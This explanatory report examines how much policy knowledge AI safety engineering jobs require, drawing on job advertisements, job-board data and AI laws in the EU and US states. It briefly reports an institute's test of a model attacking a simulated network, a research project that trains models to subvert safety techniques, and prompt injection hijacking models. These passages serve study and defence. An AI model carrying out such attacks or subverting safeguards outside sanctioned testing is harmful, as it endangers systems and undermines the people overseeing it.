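# Policy and Governance Knowledge in AI Safety Engineering

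## What do AI safety engineers do, and what does policy knowledge mean for them?

AI safety engineers are technical employees who build or run the tests, safeguards, monitoring and training methods intended to keep AI systems from causing harm. Some work for frontier developers, the companies that train the most capable models. Others work for government institutes or for ordinary firms that use AI in their products. Rules of some kind affect all of their work, and some employers want them to know something about those rules. How much they need to know depends heavily on the job.

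In April 2026, the AI Security Institute (AISI), a British government body, tested whether Claude Mythos Preview, a new model from Anthropic, could carry out a cyberattack. This was a capability evaluation, a test that measures what a model is able to do, including harmful things. *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* describes a simulated company network, built by the institute's staff, in which an attacker must complete 32 steps, from first reconnaissance to full control. Staff estimated that a human would need about 20 hours. They gave the model access to the network, directed it to attack, and allowed it up to 100 million tokens (the fragments of text that a model reads and writes). The model finished the whole attack in 3 of 10 attempts and averaged 22 steps, compared with 16 for the next best model. A month later, *Anthropic Claude Mythos cyber capabilities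 advance rapidly in new AISI tests* (Shah, 2026) reported that a newer version had finished in 6 of 10 attempts and had also completed a second simulation that the first version had failed to complete.

Most of that is engineering, but interpreting the results also takes policy judgment. The simulated network had no defenders, and the model wasn't penalized for setting off alarms, so the AI Security Institute concluded only that the model could attack small, weakly defended business systems once someone had given it access. Counting steps can't settle whether that is dangerous enough to hold a model back or restrict it to vetted customers. Somebody has to decide which attackers matter, how much help is too much, and what honest security researchers would lose if the model refused them as well. The choice of test already involves some of this judgment. A network without defenders is a sensible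 target if the concern is attacks on small firms, but a poor one if the concern is attacks on a well-guarded bank.

At an AI developer, the same task extends to the product. In Anthropic's job advertisement for a *Cyber Evaluations Engineer*, the engineer designs and runs such tests, checks how well the model's protections hold before each major release, and then helps the company's cyber policy staff turn their rules into a layered system for detecting abuse. The minimum qualifications are experience with evaluations, hands-on security work and Python, and an ability to explain results, possibly to policy staff. They do not include knowledge of law or policy. In another advertisement for much the same work, Anthropic gives the engineer more responsibility for policy. It calls the post a "dual hatted technical and policy role", mainly technical, and expects the engineer to own policy boundaries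 too.

### The main technical jobs

Alignment researchers try to make models behave as their developers intend, and to find out when they do not. One sample project in Anthropic's job posting *Research Engineer / Scientist, Alignment Science* is to train models to subvert the company's own safety techniques and see how well they do. The team also examines new models before release and documents their most worrying properties, for instance in a system card, a developer's published report on a model's tests, risks and safeguards. Anthropic describes the risks that interest the team in the terms of its own safety framework, and some of the team's experiments inform that framework. But it asks applicants for engineering and research experience and some familiarity with technical safety research, not for policy knowledge.

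Capability evaluators do the kind of work described above for cyberattacks, biological and chemical weapons, and the automation of AI research. Threat modellers work alongside them, reasoning out how a harm would come about so that the tests measure something relevant to it. The person hired for OpenAI's *Threat Modeler, Preparedness* role becomes the "central node connecting technical, governance, and policy perspectives" on frontier risk, which is about as close to policy as a technical safety job gets. A team's place in a company can be a misleading guide to its work. Anthropic's *Research Engineer / Scientist, Frontier Red Team (Cyber)* role is in the company's Policy organisation and involves building demonstrations for policymakers, but the work is security research. Anthropic recruits for it mostly on security and software skills, and experience with policymakers or other outside parties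 is only a bonus.

Safeguards engineers build safeguards into AI systems. A safeguard is any technical or organisational measure that reduces the chance or severity of harm. One example is a classifier, a program that sorts requests or answers into categories so that the developer can block some of them. In Anthropic's *ML/Research Engineer, Safeguards* (2025), the engineer trains classifiers, watches for attacks spread over many conversations, and defends against prompt injection, in which hidden instructions in a web page or document hijack the model. Anthropic tells applicants that the work contributes directly to its safety commitments, but its listed requirements don't include knowledge of policy or law. OpenAI's *Software Engineer, AI Safety* is closer to traditional platform work and involves maintaining moderation systems and fixing live incidents. OpenAI wants someone who can assess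 the risks of a new feature and reduce them without spoiling the product, which requires judgment about harm but not knowledge of any written rule.

Societal impact researchers measure how AI affects people once it is in use. Anthropic's *Research Engineer / Scientist, Societal Impacts* covers work, wellbeing, education and the values that models express. The engineers build privacy-preserving tools to study these subjects at scale, and they work with policy experts, who use some of the same tools. The results go into publications, products and the company's policy campaigns.

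Responsible AI is the name many companies give to work on fairness, transparency, privacy, safety and related concerns. A firm that screens job applicants with AI may need this work even if it doesn't train large models. *What We Know about Responsible AI Practices in Industry* (Deng, Balayn and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 161 studies of people who do this work. It found that awareness had grown and the work had become more professional, but many practitioners still lacked the training and organisational support to do it well.

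### What policy, legal and governance staff do

Policy staff write usage rules, deal with governments, and interpret laws and company commitments. Some hardly touch code. Anthropic's *Senior Safeguards Policy Lead, Cyber Harms* (2026) decides who may access the most sensitive cyber capabilities, reports to regulators, and keeps the company's commitments in line with its technical safeguards. The job does not require programming, but Anthropic wants someone comfortable with classifiers and with probes, which are detectors that read a model's internal activity. Others concentrate on the rules. Anthropic's *Policy Design Manager, Age-Appropriate Design* develops usage policies, clarifies enforcement guidelines, and advises on safety measures. Enforcement analysts then apply the rules to real accounts. One of the 32 openings in Axios' *Help wanted* (2026) was for an analyst of radiological and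 nuclear harms.

Lawyers advise on what statutes and contracts require, and governance staff manage the procedures a company uses to make and check its decisions. Companies do not always assign these duties to a separate department. At OpenAI, the Preparedness team, which does safety research, maintains the company's safety framework.

Some jobs combine policy and engineering work. Anthropic's *Technical Policy Manager, Cyber Harms* writes usage policies, but also designs capability evaluations, helps engineers train safety systems and contributes to model cards. The job requires at least five years of hands-on cybersecurity experience. A job title is therefore weak evidence of what a person must know. Job advertisements are also imperfect evidence, because they describe the applicant an employer hopes for, and those cited here come from only two companies.

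### Three things called "policy"

Suppose a user asks a model for working code to break into a server. Three sets of rules apply to the request, and people in the field call all of them policy.

The developer's usage policy is its written rules on what its models may be used for, and it goes together with rules on how the model should respond. In this case, a professional hired to test the server and a thief may type the same request, but only the professional has a good reason to make it.

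A frontier safety framework is a document in which a frontier developer publishes which dangerous capabilities it tests for and what it will do if it finds them. Staff who apply it are concerned with whether the model is good enough at such attacks to create a severe risk, rather than with the one user. Many frameworks contain capability thresholds, which are levels of dangerous capability that call for stronger protection. *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025), a comparison by the evaluation organisation METR, found them in nine of twelve frameworks.

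The company cannot rewrite public law when it becomes inconvenient. The law may cover the attack itself, and it may also require the developer to assess its models and publish how it does so.

An engineer can know one kind of policy well and the others hardly at all. For example, someone who tunes a classifier every day may know the usage policy in detail but never have read a statute. The requirement "policy knowledge" is therefore too vague to test until it is clear which kind of policy the employer means.

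Ethics differs from all three because it concerns what ought to be done whether or not a rule exists. Anthropic lists the possible welfare and moral status of AI models among its alignment team's topics. A researcher can ask whether a model's interests deserve any weight even if no usage rule, threshold or law covers the question. An engineer may also follow every rule and still think that a release is wrong.

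### Awareness, working knowledge and specialist knowledge

Employers in other technical fields have already tried to define levels of knowledge. *A cyber, digital, data and technology framework for local government*, which Britain's Local Government Association maintains, defines four levels for each skill. A person at the awareness level can describe the fundamentals, a person at the working level can apply the skill with some support, a practitioner can apply it alone, and an expert can lead others. Government Digital and Data's *Skills A to Z* uses the same four levels for accessibility. Staff at the awareness level understand that users have different needs, and staff at the working level build interfaces that meet accessibility standards.

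Nobody designed these scales for AI safety, but the working level transfers well because "with some support" implies there is somebody to ask. Here, working knowledge means understanding a rule well enough to apply it in one's own task and to recognise when a specialist is needed. Specialist knowledge covers the two upper levels.

One rule in OpenAI's framework, as quoted in *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, applies to models that reach the "High" threshold, meaning "capabilities that significantly increase existing risk vectors for severe harm". The company must have safeguards that "sufficiently minimize" the risk before it deploys such a model.

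An engineer with awareness knows that this rule exists and that a test result can delay a launch, but she could not say which results would cause a delay.

An engineer with working knowledge of policy designs her cyber tests around severe harm and does not present a high score on beginners' puzzles as conclusive. She reports that the test network had no defenders. When a product manager asks whether a new filter makes the risk small enough, she recognizes that she should not interpret the framework's word "sufficiently" alone, and she takes the question to the people responsible for the framework.

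Specialists can answer that question, or at least argue it properly. They can defend the threat model behind the threshold to the internal group that approves the threshold, and they know where the company's wording differs from the law in California or Europe.

### How the expectation arose

Company principles and ethics teams came first. Deng and colleagues began their literature search at 2018 because, in their judgment, most technology companies started to engage actively in responsible AI that year. That judgment is not a measurement, but it fits the growth in the research they found, from two studies of industry practice in 2019 to 49 in 2024. This period added named concerns, such as fairness and transparency, and people inside companies whose job was to pursue them.

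In 2020, NeurIPS, one of the largest AI conferences, required authors to include a statement of the broader impact of their work. *Navigating the Broader Impacts of AI Research* (Ashurst, Campbell et al., 2020) presented this as a response to growing concern about harmful research, including research published at NeurIPS itself. The official guidance, quoted in *Unpacking the Expressed Consequences of AI Research*, covered ethical aspects and future societal consequences, but authors received little further help. Reviewers could also flag a paper for a team of ethics experts. According to *AI Ethics Statements*, the changes drew both praise and criticism, and the chairs of the 2021 conference surveyed authors to help them review the requirement.

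Companies began publishing frontier safety frameworks in September 2023. At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, sixteen companies agreed to publish one, and four more joined later. *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* counts twelve companies that had published one by December 2025. The frameworks linked engineers' measurements to company decisions about security and release.

Binding duties arrived in 2025 and 2026. California's Senate Bill 53 requires large frontier developers to write, publish and comply with a framework. In the European Union, signatories to the code of practice that accompanies the AI Act commit to defining measurable tiers of risk. The Californian duty falls on the company, not its engineers, but a test that the company once ran to keep a voluntary promise may now be part of how it complies with the law.

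## How many AI safety jobs ask for policy knowledge?

Few safety and security jobs at AI companies list policy as a main skill. On one large specialist job board, about one in seven does, compared with more than half at government bodies. Both figures include policy specialists and managers as well as engineers. Some other studies count even more broadly, including any AI job that mentions privacy or compliance. The wording of individual advertisements shows whether an employer wants an engineer to already have policy knowledge or only to work with people who do.

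### Postings on the 80,000 Hours job board

80,000 Hours, a careers nonprofit, runs a job board for work on what it considers the world's most pressing problems. Each posting has one or more skill tags. Between March 2023 and March 2026, the board carried 3,654 postings in AI safety and security from 540 organisations. Of these, 890 (24.4%) had the policy tag, compared with 43% for research, 20.7% for software engineering and 18.7% for information security.

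That average hides very different employers.

| Group | Postings | With the policy tag | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| All postings | 3,654 | 890 | 24.4% |
| AI developers | 645 | 90 | 14.0% |
| Public institutions | 386 | 212 | 54.9% |
| UK AI Security Institute (part of the row above) | 215 | 84 | 39.1% |
| Non-governmental organisations | 440 | 131 | 29.8% |
| Academia | 229 | 51 | 22.3% |
| Leadership roles at any employer | 349 | 118 | 33.8% |

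The developers here are Anthropic, OpenAI, Meta, Google (including Google DeepMind), xAI and DeepSeek. They most often asked for information security, which appeared on 48.7% of their postings, followed by software engineering at 39.2% and research at 37.1%. Policy was much less common. These figures also include jobs outside engineering, and Google's postings ranged from an AI Safety Data Scientist to a Senior Policy Specialist for AI transparency, so the share of engineers' postings with a policy tag is probably below 14%.

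The way the tags combine gives a rough ceiling for the whole board. The most common pair is research with policy, on 414 postings, and research with software engineering comes next, on 362. Policy with software engineering, which is the pair one would expect for an engineer who needs to know policy, isn't among the eight most common. The smallest of those eight covers 104 postings. So at most 104 of the 758 software engineering postings, about 14%, can also have the policy tag, and the true number may be much lower. (Some safety engineers will be in the research category instead, where the tags can't separate a machine learning experiment from a study of export controls.)

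The UK AI Security Institute falls between a government department and an AI company in the jobs it advertises. The other public institutions had the policy tag on 128 of their 171 postings (75%) and the software engineering tag on only 11.7%. At the institute, 39.1% of postings had the policy tag and 33% had the software engineering tag. Its engineers mostly seem to be researchers as well, since 45 of its 71 software postings also had the research tag. Policy and software engineering isn't among its three most common pairs of tags, and the third most common pair appears on 24 postings, so at most 24 of the software postings also had the policy tag. The institute evidently wants both kinds of knowledge, but for roughly two thirds or more of its software jobs it doesn't look for both in one person.

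The leadership group consists of jobs at 142 organisations with words such as "Head", "Director" or "Chief" in the title. A third of these jobs had the policy tag, but they are a poor guide to engineering careers because only 2.9% had the software engineering tag. Management was by far the most common tag.

All of these numbers probably understate how often policy comes up at work, because tags record only the main skills for a job. An engineer who talks to policy staff every week may still have a job without the policy tag. The tags also don't show how much knowledge the employer wants, which could range from awareness to ten years in a ministry, or whether "policy" means a company's usage rules, its safety framework or the law. Legal skills have a separate tag, which appears on just 44 postings.

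The count also depends on which jobs are listed. 80,000 Hours lists roles that it judges could help reduce the largest risks, and it can't list jobs that employers fill without advertising. The number of postings also differs from the number of hires, because employers sometimes hire several people from one posting or advertise the same job more than once.

80,000 Hours' *Survey results* covers the staffing needs of 38 people who run organisations in the field. They found policy experience among the hardest things to find in applicants, along with the skills of a good chief of staff, fluent Mandarin, and European citizenship combined with knowledge of AI. This is evidence that policy experience is scarce, but not that many employers want it. An employer may search for months for a Mandarin speaker even if few others want one. The survey's advice that one to three years of policy experience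 is plenty is for people who want policy roles, and doesn't cover whether engineers should get any.

### AI jobs outside the safety field

Many people who work on AI have ordinary employers such as banks, hospitals and software firms. *AI Ethics and Governance in the Job Market* (Wiese, Subbu Rathinam and colleagues, 2025) covers 4,457,851 American postings for AI-related jobs from 2018 to 2023. The postings came from Lightcast, which collects job advertisements from more than 65,000 websites.

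The researchers used a list of 72 AI skills to identify postings for AI jobs, then searched those postings for 30 keywords about ethics and 58 about governance. To build these lists, they asked GPT-4 for suggestions, added terms from earlier research, and revised the result over several rounds with expert review. Each keyword also had to be in Lightcast's catalogue of skills. Their contract with Lightcast prevents them from publishing the final lists, so outsiders can't check which keywords produced most of the matches.

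The examples Wiese and colleagues do give are broad. The ethics examples include fairness, transparency, bias and privacy, and the governance examples include compliance, risk management, oversight and stakeholder engagement. If a bank advertises for a data scientist to build a fraud detector and mentions compliance with its privacy rules, the posting could count as both an ethics job and a governance job, even if the data scientist never makes an ethical decision or reads a regulation. "Stakeholder engagement" could describe the work of almost any project manager. Wiese and colleagues acknowledge that they count people who spend only part of their time on such matters, and that the data don't fully separate specialists from people who are only marginally involved.

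With that definition, the share of AI postings that mention ethics and governance skills rose from around 6% in 2018 to around 10% in 2023. It isn't entirely clear whether these percentages count the two kinds of skill together or separately. Over the whole period, 388,107 postings matched the ethics keywords, 367,439 matched the governance keywords, and 114,913 matched both. Counting each posting once gives about 641,000, or 14% of all AI postings, which is more than the share Wiese and colleagues report even for the final year. Ethics alone comes to 8.7% and governance alone to 8.2%. The 6% and 10% may therefore describe each kind of skill separately, in which case the combined share would be higher.

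AI postings nearly doubled between 2018 and 2022, then fell almost back to their 2018 level in 2023, possibly because of layoffs across the technology sector. Postings with ethics or governance skills fell less, so some of the increase in their share in 2023 came from the drop in other AI postings. On this measure, the number of postings with these skills still grew over the full five years, because they made up a larger share of roughly the same total.

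To find out which other skills these jobs call for, Wiese and colleagues used a location quotient, a ratio that normally measures how concentrated an industry is in one region:

location quotient = (share of AI ethics postings that list the skill) ÷ (share of all postings that list the skill)

In their example, a skill appears in 4% of AI ethics postings but only 1% of all postings. The quotient is 4 ÷ 1 = 4, so the skill is four times as common in AI ethics postings as in all postings. They treat any skill with a quotient above 1 as a core competency. Ethics postings scored high on skills in technology, research, policy and regulation, while governance postings leaned more towards project management and business.

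The quotient's weakness is that it compares AI ethics postings with all postings, about 39 million American job advertisements from 2023, including those for nurses and truck drivers. AI ethics postings are AI postings by definition, so they would score high on technical skills even if the ethics part had nothing to do with those skills. A comparison with other AI postings would reveal more about what ethics adds. The current quotient can't show whether employers want engineers who know ethics or ethics specialists who know engineering.

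The breakdown by occupation is more relevant to safety engineers. In 2023, computer and information research scientists had the highest share of postings with AI ethics skills, at just under 5%, though many of the remaining postings may have been for jobs unrelated to AI. Financial specialists ranked first for governance skills, which makes sense in a heavily regulated industry but has little to do with testing a frontier model for dangerous capabilities.

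A much smaller British study, *Understanding the Skills Gap between Higher Education and Industry in the UK* (Jaiswal, Kuzminykh and Modgil, 2024), found less emphasis on ethics. It collected 158 AI vacancies from LinkedIn between December 2023 and February 2024 and used a statistical classifier to sort the skills in them into twelve categories. Programming and machine learning dominated, while ethics, which covered fairness, transparency and bias detection, was among the smallest categories. This doesn't contradict the American figures, because the study measured each category's share of all the skills listed. An advertisement with ten technical skills and one line about fairness adds very little to the ethics share, but Wiese and colleagues could count it as a full match. Both results are compatible with employers mentioning ethics more often but briefly.

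Newer data are available for privacy, a neighbouring profession that makes a useful comparison because detailed laws have governed its technical work for years. In *Who Governs Data in the AI Era?*, Yener, Hassan and Bashir (2026) analysed 1,143 American privacy job postings from the summer of 2025. AI came up in 51% of the postings, and 68 job titles included "AI". Often the employer had added AI to an existing legal job, so a "Global Privacy Counsel" became a "Global Privacy Counsel, AI Governance".

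Engineers were a small part of this workforce. Privacy Counsel was the most common title, with 59 postings, compared with 28 for Privacy Engineer. When Yener and colleagues grouped the advertisements by topic, the two engineering topics covered less than 6% of them. The GDPR, the European Union's data protection law, came up 594 times, even though every job was in the United States. Only 96 postings mentioned the programming language Python. Formal credentials in AI governance were still rare. Employers named the main AI governance certificate 16 times, compared with 373 times for the leading privacy certificate. If AI governance follows the same path as privacy, much of the work will go to lawyers and compliance staff rather than engineers.

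The comparison has limits. The researchers searched for privacy titles, so they would have missed a machine learning engineer who handles personal data under another job title. They also found technical duties under legal and compliance titles, so the count of 28 understates the technical work. Finally, they matched words without checking how accurately the matches identified AI duties, and the 51% may include companies that merely introduce themselves as users of artificial intelligence.

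### What the advertisements ask for

Unlike a tag or keyword, a job advertisement shows, at least roughly, what an applicant must already know, what would count in their favour, and what the work involves once they are hired.

AI safety job advertisements contain few firm requirements on any subject. OpenAI introduces its lists of desirable qualities with "You might thrive in this role if", and Anthropic often uses "You may be a good fit if". Anthropic's advertisement for a research engineer or scientist on its Societal Impacts team requires a move to San Francisco and a bachelor's degree or equivalent experience, but says that strong candidates won't all meet every qualification. Anthropic also lists things its alignment researchers don't need, including formal certifications and "100% of the skills needed to perform the job". Neither company strictly requires these engineers to know any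 policy, but this isn't very informative, because hardly anything else is strictly required either.

A job ad's preferences are a better guide, and those for OpenAI's *Software Engineer, AI Safety* are technical. OpenAI wants someone who has run production services, can fix live systems quickly, and knows Python or can learn it fast. Experience with fraud, abuse or content safety would help. OpenAI doesn't mention legal or policy experience, and the only colleagues it names are engineers and researchers.

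The *Threat Modeler* job, by contrast, includes a duty to connect technical and policy views but does not ask for policy experience. OpenAI asks for a strong grasp of alignment research, deep experience in threat modelling or risk analysis, and an understanding of how evaluations work, which someone from computer security could have without having read an AI law. On policy, it hopes only that a suitable person would "enjoy working across technical and policy domains" and could explain risks to non-technical audiences.

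Anthropic's Societal Impacts engineering roles fall between jobs that ask for policy knowledge and jobs that don't. These engineers would benefit from some familiarity with what their policy colleagues want to know, but Anthropic lists research on the societal impacts of technology last among optional experience, after distributed systems and product management. The main list covers Python, infrastructure, unfamiliar codebases and imperfect data.

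In other jobs, policy is part of the work environment. OpenAI's *Data Scientist, Preparedness* is a job in the data science department, on a team that works under the company's own safety framework. OpenAI's *Program Manager, Safety* has to combine contributions from research, product, engineering, legal and policy staff in the company's safety reviews. That isn't an engineering job, but engineers whose work goes through the reviews can expect questions from staff outside engineering.

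So an engineer can probably get many of these jobs with no knowledge of policy and then need some fairly soon. Counting only desired skills will miss this need, while counting every mention of policy will exaggerate it by including jobs that merely involve having policy colleagues.

### Policy jobs with technical requirements

Some jobs with "policy" in the title are harder for a generalist to get than the engineering jobs. The duties of Anthropic's *Policy Manager, Chemical Weapons and High Yield Explosives* include designing and running evaluations of what a model can do with chemical weapons and explosives. The job site Simplify lists a version as *Policy Manager*, under "Legal & Compliance". The qualifications listed there include a doctorate in chemistry, chemical engineering or a related field, five to eight years or more in chemical weapons or explosives defence, and knowledge of how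 explosives can spread radioactive material.

That label shows how relying on titles or categories can mislead a study. The person hired may spend much of the week testing models and assessing threats, and the scarce knowledge is chemistry. *The World Has Arms Control Regimes, But AI Companies Are Not Answering* (Sofi, 2026) compares such employees with the verification officers of international bodies, except that they report to a company. Sofi notes that people with these backgrounds would once have worked in defence ministries or national laboratories. OpenAI reportedly advertised a nearly identical job as a "researcher" on biological and chemical risks, so much the same work can count as policy at one company and research at another.

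The combination also appears outside chemistry. Anthropic's *Policy Design Manager, Conventional Weapons* (2026), a job advertisement from August, makes one person responsible for the company's rules on conventional weapons, threat models and evaluation systems. A month earlier, Axios found Anthropic hiring analysts for chemicals and explosives, financial scams and cybercrime. At this company, at least, much of the policy work goes to people who know a particular danger well. Years in a weapons laboratory might help an engineer get one of these jobs more than a course on AI regulation would.

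OpenAI's search for a Head of Preparedness in December 2025 shows that the leader of a technical safety team can have many policy duties, in the sense of company rules. The job paid $555,000 a year plus equity, and chief executive Sam Altman warned that it would be stressful (Rogelberg, 2025, *OpenAI is hiring a ‘head of preparedness’ with a $550,000 salary*). SiliconANGLE (2025), a technology news site, reported that the new head would work across research, policy and product teams and set risk thresholds. Kalinga TV's *$555,000 salary with equity* adds that the head must make sure test results inform launches, internal policy choices and safety cases, which are structured arguments that a system is safe enough to use.

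OpenAI was looking for a senior technical person. Its job posting, *Head of Preparedness*, lists "deep technical judgment, clear communication" and an ability to guide complex work across several kinds of risk, with deep technical expertise near the top of the requirements. The person hired must know the company's safety framework extremely well, since the job is to carry it out, but OpenAI seems to think a strong technical leader can learn it. The job also has little in common with the leadership roles on the 80,000 Hours board, which often had policy tags but almost never software engineering tags.

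### Has demand risen for safety engineers?

The data show growth in policy jobs and in AI jobs generally, but they don't show that AI safety engineering jobs increasingly require policy knowledge. People could easily infer that trend from the growth in the other jobs.

80,000 Hours' *Understanding trends in our AI job postings* reports that demand for policy skills on its job board increased after mid-2023 and stayed high in 2024. But 80,000 Hours moved AI governance and policy to the top of its career rankings around the same time, which likely led it to look harder for policy jobs. It was also posting more jobs of every kind, with an average of 63 AI roles a month in 2023 and 105 in 2024, and it acknowledges that getting better at adding jobs may have influenced some of the trends. The mix of employers changed too, with fewer safety-related postings from OpenAI and more from Google DeepMind.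 Some of the increase in policy jobs is probably real, but the board's data can't show how much.

The overall share of safety postings that mention policy could also rise without any engineer's job changing. For example, a company might advertise for ten safety engineers one year without mentioning policy, then advertise the next year for ten more in the same words, plus two policy managers. The share of its safety postings that mention policy would rise from zero to one in six. If it instead added a line about its safety framework to two of the engineers' advertisements, the share would rise to one in five. The two shares are similar, but only in the second case does the company ask more of any engineer. Wiese and colleagues raise this choice, between concentrating policy skills in specialist roles and spreading them across technical staff, as an open question for employers.

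These figures also can't show whether demand has changed since 2023. The American series ends that year, when companies had only just begun to publish frontier safety frameworks and California's law did not yet exist. If frameworks and laws have changed what developers want from engineers, most of the change would have come later. The British vacancies cover one winter and the privacy postings one summer, so neither can show a trend. The 80,000 Hours board's tags run to March 2026, but the 14% for AI developers pools all three years.

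A better test would follow the same few developers' engineering job advertisements from year to year and record separately whether policy appears as a requirement, a preference or a duty. It would need a fair number of advertisements because employers aren't consistent. Anthropic, for example, has advertised much the same cyber evaluation job twice, and only one of the advertisements included ownership of policy boundaries.

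## What do AI laws require of a developer's technical staff?

Laws on frontier AI mostly bind companies rather than their employees. None of the four laws covered here (the European Union's AI Act and state laws in California, New York and Illinois) appears to require individual engineers to have policy training or a legal qualification. But a company needs engineers to test a model, protect it from thieves and find out what a misbehaving agent did, so several of its legal duties become engineering tasks. Some of those tasks are easy to do badly if the engineer doesn't know what the duty is for.

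### The AI Act's rules for general-purpose models

The AI Act's duties for companies that provide general-purpose models have applied since 2 August 2025, according to the European Commission's *General-purpose AI obligations under the AI Act*. These models can do a wide range of tasks, and other firms can build them into their products.

The current text, in the European Commission's *Article 53*, requires every provider to keep up-to-date technical documentation of how it trained and tested the model and what the evaluations found. The provider must hand this over if the AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises these models, requests it. The provider must also give firms that build on the model enough information to understand its capabilities and limits. Open-source models are exempt from both duties unless they pose systemic risk. A lawyer can assemble the documentation,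 but only the people who ran the tests know whether a score came from an earlier version of the model or whether the model needed fifty attempts to reach it.

Providers have further duties if a model poses "systemic risk", roughly the risk of large-scale harm from the most advanced capabilities. *Article 55*, on artificialintelligenceact.eu, requires them to evaluate the model, including by adversarial testing (deliberately trying to make it misbehave). They must also assess and reduce the systemic risks, report serious incidents to the AI Office without undue delay, and protect the model and its physical infrastructure from attack.

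The evaluations have to follow standardised protocols and reflect the state of the art, which keeps changing. An engineer who reruns last year's cyber tests on this year's model may no longer meet the requirement. A lawyer can't tell her whether the tests are out of date, so the legal answer depends on technical knowledge.

Until a European technical standard exists, providers can rely on a code of practice to show that they comply. Those that don't must show the Commission that they comply by other adequate means. The Safety and Security chapter of the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice (2025) turns the broad duties of Article 55 into procedures. Signatories commit to identifying and analysing systemic risks and deciding whether they are acceptable. They also agree to send the AI Office a model report with their evaluation results, safeguards and reasons for going ahead, to allocate responsibility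 for these risks across the organisation, and to report serious incidents.

Engineers who contribute to the model report are writing for a regulator, who may have only the text, whereas colleagues who read an internal memo can ask them what a number means. In allocating responsibility, a developer could also make a technical lead the formal owner of a risk, and she would then need to know what the company has told the AI Office about it.

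### A new ban that depends on safeguards

In July 2026, the EU amended the AI Act through the Digital Omnibus on AI. One amendment bans AI systems that generate child sexual abuse material, or realistic intimate images of identifiable people without their consent. It applies from 2 December 2026, according to *Digital Omnibus Regulation on AI* (2026), a summary by the law firm Abreu Advogados. The ban covers systems intended for this purpose, as well as any other system where such output is foreseeable and reproducible and the provider has no adequate safeguards.

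The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) gives examples of those safeguards, including cleaning the training data, training the model to refuse, filtering prompts and outputs, and detecting abuse. To be adequate, safeguards should match the state of the art and "demonstrably" prevent the output or make it sufficiently unlikely. So somebody has to measure how often the safeguards fail, including when users try to get around them.

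That measurement can itself be a legal problem, because an engineer who tests whether an image model will produce child abuse material may end up creating some. The regulation allows for red-teaming (attacking a system on purpose to find its weaknesses) where national law provides a defence, and national laws may differ. She can't be expected to know the criminal law of every member state, but she should know to ask whether the test is legal before she runs it.

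### The American state laws

California was the first state to pass a law on frontier AI safety. Governor Gavin Newsom signed SB 53 on 29 September 2025, effective 1 January 2026, according to Goodwin's *California Moves to Regulate Frontier AI With a Focus on Catastrophic Risk* (2025). He had vetoed a stricter bill the year before. SB 53 requires large developers to have a framework for assessing and reducing catastrophic risks, such as help with making weapons, cyberattacks and loss of control over a model. A large developer is one with annual revenue above $500 million, according to the legislation tracker BillTrack50. Developers must also publish transparency reports about their models and report critical safety incidents to the state's Office of Emergency Services, according to the California Legislature's analysis of the bill. The law also protects whistleblowers.

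New York's amended RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315 follow the same template, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026). The RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027, according to Mondaq's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act For Frontier AI Models* (2026). Governor JB Pritzker signed SB 315 on 6 July 2026, and Carahsoft, a technology vendor, gives the same effective date for it. In December 2026, California's law is therefore the only one of the three in effect. The overlap makes the laws easier to learn. MultiState's *State AI Safety Laws Expand as Illinois Adopts Third-Party Oversight* describes their definitions and requirements as nearly identical, and reports that OpenAI has endorsed the shared model as the basis for a national standard.

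These laws give legal weight to documents that engineers already help to write. In Illinois, a large developer must publish summaries of its catastrophic risk assessments, their results and how much outside evaluators were involved. Crowell & Moring's *Illinois Imposes Transparency and Safety Obligations on Frontier AI Systems* notes that a developer can use a system card to provide the information required in a transparency report. An engineer who writes in that card that "the model showed no dangerous cyber capability" after only a few short tests creates both a scientific and a legal problem for her company.

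The Illinois framework must also cover risks from a company's internal use of its models, according to LegiScan's *IL SB0315* (2026). This matters for engineers because they may work with a model for months before the public does, sometimes with its safeguards switched off.

Illinois goes further than the other two states by requiring an audit. Developers with more than $500 million in revenue in the previous year must hire an independent third party each year to check whether they comply with the law's framework requirements. According to the law firm Wilson Sonsini, this requirement starts on 1 January 2028, or 90 days after a developer first qualifies as large. The auditor can't have a financial interest in the developer and must have access to all necessary materials. The developer must publish a summary and a redacted report within 30 days. Penalties are up to $1 million for a first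 violation and $3 million for each later one.

According to DLA Piper (2026), Illinois has the only American AI law that requires a third-party audit, although members of Congress have circulated a draft with a similar requirement and Virginia has told officials to study the idea. If federal rules are adopted, Illinois may accept compliance with them instead, provided they are at least as strict. Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* describes the process for deciding this.

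For engineers, an audit mostly means keeping evidence. Suppose a company promises in its framework to test whether each new model can help with cyberattacks before releasing it. An auditor will probably want to know which version the staff tested, when, with what tools, and who received the results. An engineer who ran the right test but kept only the final score can't prove it.

### From legal duty to technical task

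| Legal duty | Technical task | What the engineer must understand |
|---|---|---|
| Keep documentation of a general-purpose model (AI Act, Article 53) | Record training, tests and results for each version | A regulator may rely on the file without being able to ask her about it |
| Evaluate models with systemic risk (AI Act, Article 55) | Design and run capability evaluations and adversarial tests | An old test suite may no longer meet the standard |
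| Secure the model and its infrastructure (AI Act, Article 55) | Restrict access to the model and detect intruders | The duty covers the physical infrastructure as well as the model |
| Prevent banned sexual imagery (AI Act, Article 5) | Train refusals, build filters and measure their failures | Providers must plan for foreseeable misuse, and some tests need legal advice first |
| Publish transparency reports (all three states) | Supply results and their limits for the system card | How strong a claim the evidence can support |
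| Report incidents (AI Act and all three states) | Keep logs, reconstruct events and raise the alarm | The deadline may come before she has finished investigating |
| Undergo an annual audit (Illinois, from 2028) | Keep proof of tests and safeguards | What the company's own framework promises |

The middle column is ordinary engineering. Most of the right-hand column is knowledge that a well-informed colleague could explain in an hour or so. It is closer to the working knowledge of policy described earlier than to a specialist's knowledge.

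### Training and qualifications

The AI Act contains a duty on "AI literacy", which could easily be mistaken for a requirement to train engineers in policy. Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) compares the old and new texts and shows that the duty has become weaker. Article 4 used to require providers and deployers (organisations that use AI systems in their work) to do their best to ensure that staff had a sufficient level of AI literacy. They now have to take measures to support the development of AI literacy, but don't have to guarantee that any individual reaches a specific level.

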